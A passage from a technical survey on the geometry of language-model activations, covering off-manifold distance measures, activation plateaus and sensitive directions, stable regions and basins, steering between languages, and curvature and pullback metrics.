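| Cosine with (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | undefined | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.40 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Local-PCA residual at the nearest point | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest local-PCA residual | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Error of the four-latent SAE | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

### Splitting a displacement into parts

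A single distance does not show what kind of change has occurred. McKenzie (2026), in *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement*, proposes a way to distinguish two kinds. The method comes from neuroscience, where chemicals such as norepinephrine can make many neurons more excitable at once, so a new pattern of brain activity might be a familiar pattern made stronger or one the brain had not produced before.

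The method starts from a point p on the manifold and splits the displacement $r = \hat h - p$ into three perpendicular parts. The tangential part runs along the manifold. The gain part follows the line from the origin through p, after removing any tangential component from that direction. Whatever remains is the off-manifold part. If $P_T$ projects onto the tangent directions and $g$ is the gain direction with length 1, the fractions are

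$$T = \frac{\|P_T r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}, \qquad G = \frac{(g\cdot r)^2}{\|r\|^2}, \qquad O = 1 - T - G$$

For the test point, r is (0.3, 0, 0.4). The tangential fraction is 0, the gain fraction is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 and the off-manifold fraction is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. McKenzie uses "off-manifold" only for the last part, although the gain part also takes the point off the circle. The fractions need to be reported with the length of r, because a step a hundred times smaller in the same direction gives the same fractions.

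The gain direction depends on the origin. If we again lift the circle and test point to height 10, "away from the origin" means almost straight up, and the same displacement becomes 73% gain and 27% off-manifold. McKenzie justifies using the origin because zero activity has a special meaning in neurons. Anyone applying the method to a neural network needs a separate argument for why the origin is special there.

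#### Where the change began

In brain recordings, the state before a change is often unknown. McKenzie's method replaces it with an anchor, the average of the k reference points nearest to the test point. It then runs PCA on those k points to get the tangent directions.

The anchor is not the starting state, which can't be determined from the final position alone. The point (1.3, 0, 0.4) could have started at (1, 0, 0) or at (0, 1, 0), a quarter of the way round the circle. In the second case, the true fractions would be 0.59 tangential, 0.35 gain and 0.06 off-manifold. The method would report 0, 0.36 and 0.64 in both cases, because it selects neighbours using only the test point's final position. It therefore misses most movement along the manifold.

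Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they usually know which activation they altered. McKenzie notes that knowing the starting state removes the uncertainty about the anchor's position. It does not fix errors in the tangent directions or in the assumed number of dimensions.

#### Sources of bias

When the manifold is curved, the anchor lies off it, because the average of points on an arc lies inside the arc. If the neighbours cover half a radian on each side of (1, 0, 0), the anchor is at about (0.96, 0, 0). The outward step then looks longer than it was, and the off-manifold fraction falls from 0.64 to 0.58. For an inward step to (0.7, 0, 0.4), the same error raises the fraction from 0.64 to 0.70.

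McKenzie shows that this pull is about $\ell^2/2$ times the mean curvature, where ℓ is the typical spread of the neighbours along the manifold. Larger neighbourhoods therefore increase the pull, and they reduce the random error in the anchor's position only if the manifold has more than two dimensions.

More reference data reduce both the curvature pull and the random error. On a sphere of radius 1 with 1,000 reference points and 20 neighbours, the pull is about 0.02 and the random error about 0.05. The pull is inversely proportional to the number of reference points, while the random error shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Uneven sampling adds another error. Near an edge, or where the density changes quickly, more of the neighbours lie on one side of the point, which tilts the fitted tangent directions.

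A wrong estimate of the manifold's dimension can do more damage. An overestimate treats some normal directions as tangent. When curvature outweighs noise, the first extra direction PCA picks is the one in which the manifold bends. On the circle, assuming two dimensions makes the whole plane tangent, so the outward 0.36 counts as tangential and the gain direction no longer exists. Random extra directions would matter little in a large space, where ten out of about 4,000 would absorb 0.25% of an off-manifold displacement on average. McKenzie did not simulate underestimates, but expects them to make real movement along the manifold count as off-manifold.

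McKenzie organises these problems into seven conditions. "Partly" and "no" in the last column mean that the recorded points alone are not enough to settle the matter.

| Condition | If it fails | Can the data show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours lie on one sheet of the manifold | The anchor falls between sheets, which can look like gain or novelty | No |
| The assumed dimension is right | Normal and tangent directions get mixed up | No |
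| The fitted tangent directions are accurate | Parts of the displacement go into the wrong fraction | No |
| The anchor is close to the manifold | Curvature shifts the starting point | Partly |
| A usable gain direction exists | The split between gain and off-manifold is undefined or unstable | Yes |
| The direction of curvature is known | Anchor error may count as gain or as off-manifold | No |
| The displacement is large compared with the anchor's random error | The fractions are mostly noise | Yes |

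Some of the conditions can be checked from the data, and these checks can give early warning. For instance, a researcher can increase the assumed dimension by one and see whether the gain direction suddenly collapses into the tangent space. Checking the remaining conditions requires outside knowledge of the manifold, and Koulakis and Seibold point out that quantities such as curvature are rarely observable in realistic data.

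McKenzie tested the method only on simulated manifolds such as spheres and tori. It has not yet been shown to give reliable fractions for language model activations, whose manifolds have unknown dimension and probably uneven density. Even with better estimates, two displacements can have the same off-manifold fraction when one has no effect on the next layer's output and the other changes it strongly.

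### Comparing whole sets of points

Researchers often want to know whether an intervention produces unnatural activations in general. The earth mover's distance compares a set of natural activations $h_i$ with a set of altered ones $\hat h_j$:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|h_i - \hat h_j\|$$

Each point has an equal share of the total weight, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved between $h_i$ and $\hat h_j$. If we move every point of the circle 0.3 outward and 0.4 up, the distance between the old and new sets is 0.5.

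The earth mover's distance captures the shape of a distribution, including holes and clusters, but it ignores which altered point came from which original. Rotating the circle by half a turn moves every point by 2 but leaves the distance between the two distributions at zero. If position on the circle stands for a day of the week, every activation now represents the wrong day. Because the measure is an average, it can also hide a few extreme cases. Moving 1% of the points by 50 can give the same result as moving all of them by 0.5.

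The measured distance between two finite samples is above zero even when both come from the same distribution. In a 768-dimensional standard Gaussian, two random points are about 39 apart, and among a few thousand samples, few pairs will be much closer. Shifting one whole sample by 5 raises the typical distance between pairs by less than 1%. Grant and colleagues' comparison between two sets of natural activations is therefore essential, because without it readers could mistake this baseline distance for an effect of the intervention.

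The Fréchet distance is easier to estimate because it uses only means and covariances. It is therefore zero between the circle and its matching Gaussian surrogate, even though the surrogate also covers the circle's empty interior.

### Setting a baseline

Raw values from any distance measure need to be compared with those of natural activations. The simplest procedure is to split natural activations into a reference set and a held-out set, then score the held-out points and the test points against the reference set in the same way. A test point that is farther from the reference set than 97% of held-out points is at the 97th percentile. Using percentiles removes the effects of units, dimension and sampling gaps, which make a raw distance of 10 impossible to interpret on its own.

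The held-out points should match the test points in every respect except the intervention, including layer and token position. Vogels and colleagues took activations from the ends of prompts because those at answer tokens might follow a different distribution. Word frequency can also matter. Bernas and colleagues cite earlier findings that common tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. If the intervention is supposed to produce a particular concept, the held-out points should be activations for that concept.

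With 1,000 held-out points, percentiles cannot distinguish between points that lie beyond the largest natural distance, so for extreme points it helps to also give the distance as a multiple of the natural median. Norms, Mahalanobis distances and densities need to be checked for both unusually low and unusually high values, since the circle's centre looks too normal on some of them. Researchers can also include displacement as a covariate in later analyses. However, a normal score does not show that an intervention worked through the network's usual mechanism.

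Each measure can miss some off-distribution points, so it makes sense to combine a global measure, such as Mahalanobis distance, with a local one, such as the residual at the nearest natural point. But using more measures also produces more false alarms. If five independent measures each flag 5% of natural points, at least one of them will flag about 23%. A researcher who reports a test point's most extreme percentile across the measures should therefore compute the same quantity for every held-out natural point and compare the test point's value with that distribution.

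## Plateaus, basins and sensitive directions in language models

Since 2024, researchers have moved language models' activations away from natural data in small steps and measured how the output changes. They judge whether a change is unusual by comparing it with the change at a supposedly neutral test point. Some of the early findings weakened or disappeared when later experiments used more realistic comparison points, but others held.

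### Response curves

The experiment starts from a natural activation x at an early layer, usually at the last token of a short text. The researcher replaces x with x + αd, where d is a direction and α is the step length, then runs the remaining layers and measures how much the output differs from that of the unaltered run. The response curve plots this difference against α. An activation plateau is a stretch at the start of the curve where the output barely changes, and a sensitive direction is one along which the plateau ends early.

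There are two common measures of the change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original next-token probabilities $p_i$ with the altered ones $q_i$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The other measure is the ordinary distance between the original and altered activations at a late layer.

The choice of measure affects the shape of the curve. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the activations are unchanged, so its curve starts out flat for any smooth network. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the KL curve looked like a step even when they altered activations just before GPT-2 converts them into token probabilities, where no layers remain that could create a plateau. They therefore relied on distance at the final layer, which for GPT-2 rises gently at first and then steeply.

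### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

The early experiments tested a theory about superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Many researchers believe that language models use it. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature also produces a little spurious activity along others. Hänni and colleagues concluded from theoretical work that a network computing in this way needs error correction, which suppresses small spurious activity and preserves real features. If so, a small random step should have less effect than a step of the same length along a single feature, because the random step spreads over many features and should be mostly suppressed.

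Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested both predictions on ten-token texts by altering activations after the first layer of GPT-2 small. In their first comparison, the KL divergence barely changed until a natural activation had turned by about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately when they started from Gaussian surrogates with the same mean and covariance as natural activations.

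They then kept the natural starting points and moved toward either another natural activation or a Gaussian surrogate. The output changed sooner when they moved toward the natural activation. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, cautioned that the plateau result might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

A few months earlier, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, had replaced GPT-2 small's activations across 2 million tokens with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

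Gurnee found that shrinkage did not explain the gap, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's norm had almost no effect. The gap also did not depend on errors accumulating across the text, because the ratio at a token still exceeded 2 when only that token was altered. Compared with 500 random points for the same token, some reconstructions did about average damage and others did far more.

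Gurnee also suggested that the random points might be a bad baseline. If half the dimensions have no effect on a model's output, and all of the SAE's error falls in the other half, a random step wastes half of its squared length on those dimensions. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so the SAE error would increase it about twice as much as the random step. A ratio of 4.5 would require that only about 22% of the dimensions affect the output.

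### A more realistic baseline

Lee and Heimersheim tested that suggestion and found a second problem, this time in the comparison of destinations: the −x term in any direction that leads from x towards a target. They compared five kinds of direction in GPT-2 small, where r stands for a natural activation other than x, and s for a Gaussian surrogate:

| Direction | Formula | Follows natural covariance? | Contains −x? |
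|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | random unit vector | No | No |
| Surrogate difference | s − x | Yes | Yes |
| Real difference | r − x | Yes | Yes |
| Surrogate mixture | s₁ − s₂ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | Yes | No |

At equal step lengths, the differences changed the output more than the mixtures did, and the surrogate mixtures changed it more than isotropic directions did, so both suspected flaws had a measurable effect.

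Subtracting x matters because it affects how far a step turns the activation. Suppose x and r are perpendicular and have the same norm. Moving halfway from x to r shifts the activation by 0.71 of its norm and turns it by 45 degrees. A step of the same length at right angles to x turns it by only 35 degrees. GPT-2 normalises activations before each block, which removes most information about their length, so the extra turning is likely to increase the effect.

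The new baselines also made SAE errors look less unusual. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than isotropic points at the same distance, but steps along the two kinds of mixture usually did about as much damage as the reconstructions. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents all came close to the surrogate mixture in the damage they did. The remaining gap varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

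The revision removes the main evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors are still not random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Errors can be this predictable and still be no more harmful than a typical perturbation of the same length.

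The baseline matters just as much for individual SAE latent directions. All the SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim tested had latents that affected the output more than isotropic directions did. When the baseline was the surrogate mixture, the result depended on the type of SAE and on how many latents were active at once. Latents from SAEs with fewer active latents had larger effects. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, did not produce more influential latents than ordinary SAEs.

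The real and surrogate mixtures had almost the same effect, so Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the −x term had probably influenced the earlier result about sensitive directions. Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 post expressing less confidence in that result.

However, the −x term cannot fully explain the difference, because both directions in the original experiment included it. Switching to mixtures removed that term, but it also removed the natural destination, since a step from x along r₁ − r₂ doesn't lead to any particular natural activation. Heimersheim and Mendel also ran a version that kept the norm fixed, and natural targets again produced earlier changes. On such a path, only the part of the direction perpendicular to x matters, and that part is the same for r − x as for r. The destination may therefore explain some of the difference.

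### Moving towards synthetic activations

Giglemiani and colleagues compared types of target directly by moving natural activations in GPT-2 small towards other natural activations, Gaussian surrogates and the three kinds of synthetic activation described earlier, which combine SAE latents. Every direction contained −x, so that term did not bias the comparison. They took 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final-layer distance rose fastest. They repeated the experiment with each step covering 1% of the distance to the target.

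| Target | Steepest step, fixed length | Steepest step, % of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 41.1 | 51.7 |
| SAE latents matched for frequency and angles ("structured") | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| SAE latents matched for frequency | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| SAE latents chosen at random | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Gaussian surrogate | 52.5 | 64.9 |

The natural targets were about 40 away on average. The output typically changed fastest around step 41.1, at a distance of 20.6, which is about halfway to the target. For Gaussian surrogates at a similar distance, the output changed fastest about two-thirds of the way.

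When steps are measured as a percentage of the total distance, the three SAE recipes perform similarly, with randomly chosen latents doing slightly better than the structured recipe. The structured activations look clearly best with fixed steps, but much of that advantage arises because the frequency-matched activations were farther from the starting points. All three recipes imitate natural activations much better than the Gaussian surrogates do, which suggests that SAE latents capture something about the model that means and covariances leave out.

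Synthetic activations resembled natural ones less closely as the starting points of paths than as the targets. Giglemiani and colleagues moved each type of activation towards a random target and recorded when the final-layer distance passed 20. Natural activations had the strongest plateaus. Structured activations had weak plateaus, similar to those around Gaussian surrogates, and frequency-matched activations had the weakest. SAE reconstruction error explained little of these differences.

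### Stable regions

Plateaus around two natural activations suggest a boundary between them. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for such boundaries by moving in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's. They used the last token's activation after the first layer in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

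In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The output stayed near the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed near the second's. For prompts about "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret the jump as a boundary between two stable regions, and the lack of a jump as a sign that both prompts lie in one region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

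Untrained OLMo models with random weights served as a control and gave nearly straight curves across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The curves became sharper during training and were also sharper in larger models. Neither the architecture nor the straight path can explain the jumps by itself, because both were also present in the tests of untrained models. But most of each path lies between natural activations, so the curves show how training shaped the model's response to activations that may never arise naturally.

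Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Plateaus did appear in Gemma-2-9B in later experiments that used paths with a fixed norm.

#### How the layers build plateaus

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large through its layers. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper, so the effect depended mainly on how many layers lay between the altered activation and the measurement. The plateaus vanished when they froze each MLP block's output at its average along the path. Freezing the attention blocks in the same way had a relatively small effect. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation, but that version had been fine-tuned from a normalised model and could have inherited them.

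Small distortions can build up in this way without any single layer having a sharp threshold. Let t be the fraction of the way from one activation to the other, and suppose every layer changes it to

$$f(t)=3t^2-2t^3$$

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and pushes other values towards the nearer end. A point 30% of the way along moves to 22% after one layer, 12% after two and 4% after three. The slope at the midpoint grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, reaching about 3.4 after three.

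Image classifiers show a related pattern. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a network's hidden layers stretch small regions of input space. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, a shallow network with random weights stretches space symmetrically around the origin. Training on classification tasks broke this symmetry and increased stretching near the boundaries between classes. This happened in small networks trained on two-dimensional tasks and in deeper ones trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. A 2026 version of the study is titled *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*.

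These experiments suggest that training a network to tell inputs apart can be enough to concentrate change at boundaries. However, the networks were not language models, and the experiments did not test for superposition.

### Basins along circular paths

Finlayson and colleagues extended this work to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and added comparisons with several kinds of surrogate. They had first tried straight paths, but these reached activations with very large norms. In some models, normalisation keeps each block's update from growing with the activation, so making the activation ten times longer shrinks the update's relative effect about tenfold. At the far ends of a straight path, the layers of such models do little more than add a constant vector.

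They switched to circles centred on the origin, on which every point has the same norm:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\|x\|\left(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta\right)$$

Here $\hat x$ is x scaled to length 1 and u is a unit vector perpendicular to x. The path starts at x and reaches a multiple of u at 90 degrees and −x at 180 degrees. If f stands for one or more layers, the output traces a closed curve $\eta(\theta)=f(\gamma(\theta))$. Keeping the norm constant solves the problem of straight paths, but most of the circle is still far from natural data.

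#### Norm growth

One measurement is the factor by which the layers lengthen an activation, $\|\eta(\theta)\|/\|\gamma(\theta)\|$. At most layers, natural activations lay in a broad basin of moderate growth, often on a small peak inside it, with much higher growth on either side of the basin. Some early and late layers lacked this pattern. In OLMo and parts of Qwen, a smaller basin also surrounded −x.

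Norm-matched random vectors fell outside the basin. Gaussian and coordinate-shuffled surrogates fell inside it but usually missed the small peak, and at many layers they became shorter. A shorter output means the update points partly against the activation, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions.

Finlayson and colleagues then used norm growth alone to classify activations as natural or surrogate. They evaluated the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen surrogate, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the worst and best layers they reported for Gaussian surrogates, along with results for a second test based on barriers.

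| Model | Norm growth, worst layer | Norm growth, best layer | Barrier, Gaussian | Barrier, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.478 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

Norm growth separates the two groups very well at some layers and no better than chance at others. The best layer's result is slightly inflated because it is the highest of many noisy results, but values above 0.9 at many layers are too consistent to be luck.

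#### Barriers between pairs

The second measurement is the speed of the output along the circle, $\|\dot\eta(\theta)\|$. The layers spread neighbouring points apart where the speed is high and pack them together where it is low. Natural activations and surrogates both sat in low-speed basins, with peaks about 90 degrees away on each side. Neither the speed at a single activation nor the whole speed profile after just one layer could distinguish the groups.

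Finlayson and colleagues took two activations, rescaled the second to the norm of the first, drew a circle through both, and followed the circle through several layers. Two natural activations usually lay in separate basins with a high-speed barrier between them, while two surrogates generally shared a basin. The table gives the AUROCs for distinguishing 128 natural pairs from surrogate pairs by the height of the barrier.

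This is stronger evidence than the original comparison in GPT-2, because no single statistic that the Gaussian or shuffled surrogates share with natural activations can explain the barriers. However, neither surrogate preserves clusters. If natural activations form clusters and training has made the layers keep them apart, Gaussian samples would tend to fall between the clusters and have no barriers of their own.

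In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text, leaving only the beginning-of-sequence token. This isolates the MLP blocks, but the model would not normally produce the activation in that setting. The norm-growth profiles looked similar when they restored the text.

### Steering between languages

If natural activations lie in separate basins, steering might work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They computed the steering direction at layer 16 by subtracting the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia. Speed profiles along this direction showed two basins, one where activations led mostly to English tokens and another where they led to Chinese ones.

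This suggested a way to choose the steering strength separately for each token. The method finds the basin that contains the original activation, then moves the activation to the lowest-speed point of a basin in the Chinese direction. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, the output is probably already Chinese, and the method leaves the activation unchanged. In the remaining cases, fewer than 0.5%, it uses a fixed strength tuned in advance.

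The test used 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from general web text, always taking the model's most probable next token. The table gives the percentages of Chinese and non-Chinese tokens. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither group. "Best possible" means choosing the ideal strength for each token after seeing the results.

| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Web: Chinese | Web: non-Chinese |
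|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, fixed | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Basin-based | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The basin method beat the tuned strength on both sets. It closed 9% of the gap to the best possible share of Chinese tokens on Wikipedia, which also supplied the tuning data, and 41% on web text. The basins therefore help determine how far to steer, especially on text unlike the tuning data. This result holds whether or not the steered activations resemble natural Chinese ones, which the experiment did not measure.

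### Error correction and simpler explanations

The evidence for plateaus around natural activations is now good. The plateaus appear in several model families, under two measures of distance, and whether or not the norm is fixed. It is less clear that they come from the kind of error correction that superposition would require.

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's results offered an explanation that doesn't involve superposition. A model that performs well has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its response should be stable around natural activations, but training doesn't push it to be stable around unnatural ones. If later layers read information along particular directions, steps along those directions will also change the output more than random steps, which are nearly perpendicular to all of them.

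Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be stable but not the mechanism that makes it stable. He had tested whether the final conversion to probabilities was responsible by altering activations at the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, and the difference between natural and random directions disappeared. The intermediate layers must therefore contribute, but they could do so through the gradual sharpening that Shinkle and Heimersheim observed, without a mechanism dedicated to suppressing interference.

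Finlayson and colleagues offer further evidence for error correction. When they inserted surrogates into Llama, the surrogates' norm growth approached that of natural activations over the following layers, as if the model were moving them back to typical regions of activation space. But the residual stream may come to look more ordinary simply because every layer adds its own output to it, which shrinks the inserted vector's share of the total.

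#### Testing directions against their mixtures

The most specific test so far compares steps along candidate features with steps along mixtures of them. It developed from a March 2026 post, *Finding features in transformers*, which found that plateaus ended much earlier along contrastive directions than along random ones. A contrastive direction is the difference between average activations on matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. The random directions were differences between natural activations, so the comparison did not use the isotropic baseline. SAE latents behaved much like the random directions.

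A strong response could simply mean that a direction is important to the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore asked whether a model responds less to an even mixture of two directions than to either one alone. They modelled the response to a displacement v as

$$R(v)=F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions, the $w_i$ are their weights and F is some function of the total. If p = 2, mixing two perpendicular directions gives no advantage or disadvantage once their individual sensitivities are taken into account. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to go further to end the plateau. Error correction predicts the second outcome, because a mixture only partly matches each feature.

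In Gemma-2-9B, they estimated p for several kinds of direction:

| Direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Top PCA axes | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The most important control is the random differences, which are averages of 30 differences between natural activations. They are built like the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts have no concept in common, so natural covariance cannot explain the higher value for contrastive directions. The contrastive result also held in five other models, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidate features.

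The MELBO result is weaker evidence. MELBO searches for directions with an especially large effect on later layers, so a smaller response to their mixtures may partly reflect this selection. The SAE result doesn't contradict the March post, because p measures how two directions compare with their mixtures, not how sensitive either one is. The June experiment also used the latents most active across a large sample of text.

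The effect is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, the displacement needed along an even mixture is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times the displacement needed along either direction alone. That is about 5% more at the median contrastive value of $p$, 2.30, compared with 41% more if each feature had a fully independent threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect estimates of the true features pull $p$ towards 2. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

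They also acknowledge an explanation that doesn't require features to be fixed directions. If natural activations lie on a curved manifold, the layers might return small off-manifold displacements to it, which would broadly fit the same measurements. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest p also turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone is not enough to identify a feature.

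## Curvature and other geometry computed from derivatives

The plateau experiments moved activations a measurable distance. Derivatives describe the response to very small steps, so a researcher can compute them at a natural activation without building a distant test point. This removes only part of the problem, because most directions at a natural activation lead off the manifold, and derivatives in those directions describe changes that never occur in natural data.

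### The Jacobian and the pullback metric

The Jacobian J of a function is the table of its first derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A short step δ changes the output by about Jδ. For example, the function B(x, y) = (x, y, xy) has the Jacobian

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\y&x\end{pmatrix}$$

At the point (2, 0), a step of 0.1 in y changes the output by (0, 0.1, 0.2), which has length 0.22. The same step in x changes the output by only 0.1.

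The squared length of the output change is

$$\|J\delta\|^2=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta=\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

The matrix G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which gives each small step in the input space the length of the corresponding step in the output space. At (2, 0) it has 1 and 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. G usually varies from point to point, so the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its short steps, each measured with the local G. The shortest path between two points is a geodesic, which may be curved.

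In a language model, the output can be a later activation or the next-token probabilities. For probabilities, researchers often use the Fisher metric, which is based on KL divergence. If J is the Jacobian of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities p, then

$$G_F=J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G_F\,\delta$$

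Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and a step changes the difference between their logits by 0.2. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.005. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the divergence is about 0.0002. The Fisher metric can therefore be small because the model is confident, even where the logits are sensitive to the step.

### Curvature and holonomy

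If we carry an arrow around a closed loop on a flat table without turning it, it comes back pointing the same way, but on a globe it may not. Suppose we start with an arrow at the north pole that points along a meridian, and carry it down that meridian to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator, and back up to the pole. It returns rotated by 90 degrees. This rotation is called the loop's holonomy.

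For a small loop on a surface, the arrow turns by approximately the Gaussian curvature multiplied by the enclosed area. On a sphere, this rule is exact. The loop above encloses an area of π/2 on a globe of radius 1 and turns the arrow by π/2 radians, so the curvature is 1.

A surface can bend without having Gaussian curvature. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube bends it, but an arrow carried around a small loop on the tube still returns pointing the same way. In activation space, how much the arrow turns also depends on the plane containing the loop, so a researcher has to choose two directions as well as a point.

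### Two functions that agree on the data

Compare B with the simpler function A(x, y) = (x, y, 0), and suppose that all natural data lie on the line y = 0. Both functions return (x, 0, 0) there, so no training loss computed from their outputs on that line can distinguish them. Their geometry is nevertheless different:

| Point | On the data line? | Stretch in x, A and B | Stretch in y, A and B | Curvature, A and B |
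|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and −1 |
| (2, 0) | Yes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2.24 | 0 and −0.04 |
| (0, 1) | No | 1 and 1.41 | 1 and 1 | 0 and −0.25 |

The data determine only the stretch along the line. At (2, 0), a natural point, the two functions stretch a step off the line by different amounts. At the origin their metrics are identical but their curvatures differ, because curvature depends on how the metric changes around a point. Parallel-transporting an arrow around a loop of radius 0.1 centered at the origin rotates it by about 1.8 degrees under B and not at all under A. Replacing xy with 10xy would make the curvature at the origin −100, again without changing any output on the data.

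Mackey and colleagues prove a similar result about slopes for manifolds in general. In trained networks, the architecture and the training method help select one function from the many that fit the training data. For example, in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained small networks to compute XOR from two angles but withheld a block of angle combinations. Networks with small initial weights gave the right outputs in the withheld block, but those with large initial weights did not, even though both had the same training data.

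### The lesson from generative models

Researchers met this problem earlier in generative models, which turn a point z in a small latent space into something like an image. The usual aim was to find distances and paths in latent space that follow the data. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, studied variational autoencoders, whose decoder gives each pixel a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z). The average pullback metric of such a decoder has two parts:

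$$\bar G=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

The second part should lengthen paths through regions where the decoder is uncertain. But the network that computes σ is trained only on latent points with data nearby, and Arvanitidis and colleagues found that its estimates elsewhere were arbitrary, sometimes high and sometimes low. They replaced it with a network whose uncertainty estimate grows with distance from the data. This made paths that strayed from the data longer, so the shortest paths stayed close to it.

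Using the corrected distances to group handwritten digits raised the clustering score (F-measure) from 78% to 94% on one set of three digits, and from 65% to 81% on the hardest set. However, the method has a setting that controls how quickly uncertainty grows, so the curvature away from the data is partly the researcher's choice.

*Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) shows that a metric learned without an uncertainty term can give the wrong shortest paths. The test data came from a circle bent into a 1,000-dimensional space, so the correct shortest paths in latent space were circular arcs. A regression with a Gaussian kernel learned the right metric near dense data, but its output became constant far from the data. The metric there fell to zero, so paths through those regions, which Hauberg calls "teleports", had zero length. Adding a linear term to the regression made the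 metric constant but nonzero far from the data, and the shortest paths became nearly straight lines through the hole in the circle.

A Gaussian process, which estimates its own uncertainty, recovered roughly circular paths. Hauberg compared the estimated paths with the true arcs using the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point on either curve lies from the other curve. The average distance was 0.86 for the Gaussian process, 5.44 for the kernel regression without uncertainty and 2.83 for an ordinary autoencoder. The autoencoder's path lengths correlated at 0.975 with the true lengths even though its paths were almost straight, so checking only the lengths would have missed the error.

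This result also changed the interpretation of Shao and colleagues' earlier finding that most shortest paths in their generative models were straight. They had suggested that most data manifolds are flat, but Hauberg argues that this flatness was most likely an artefact of ignoring uncertainty.

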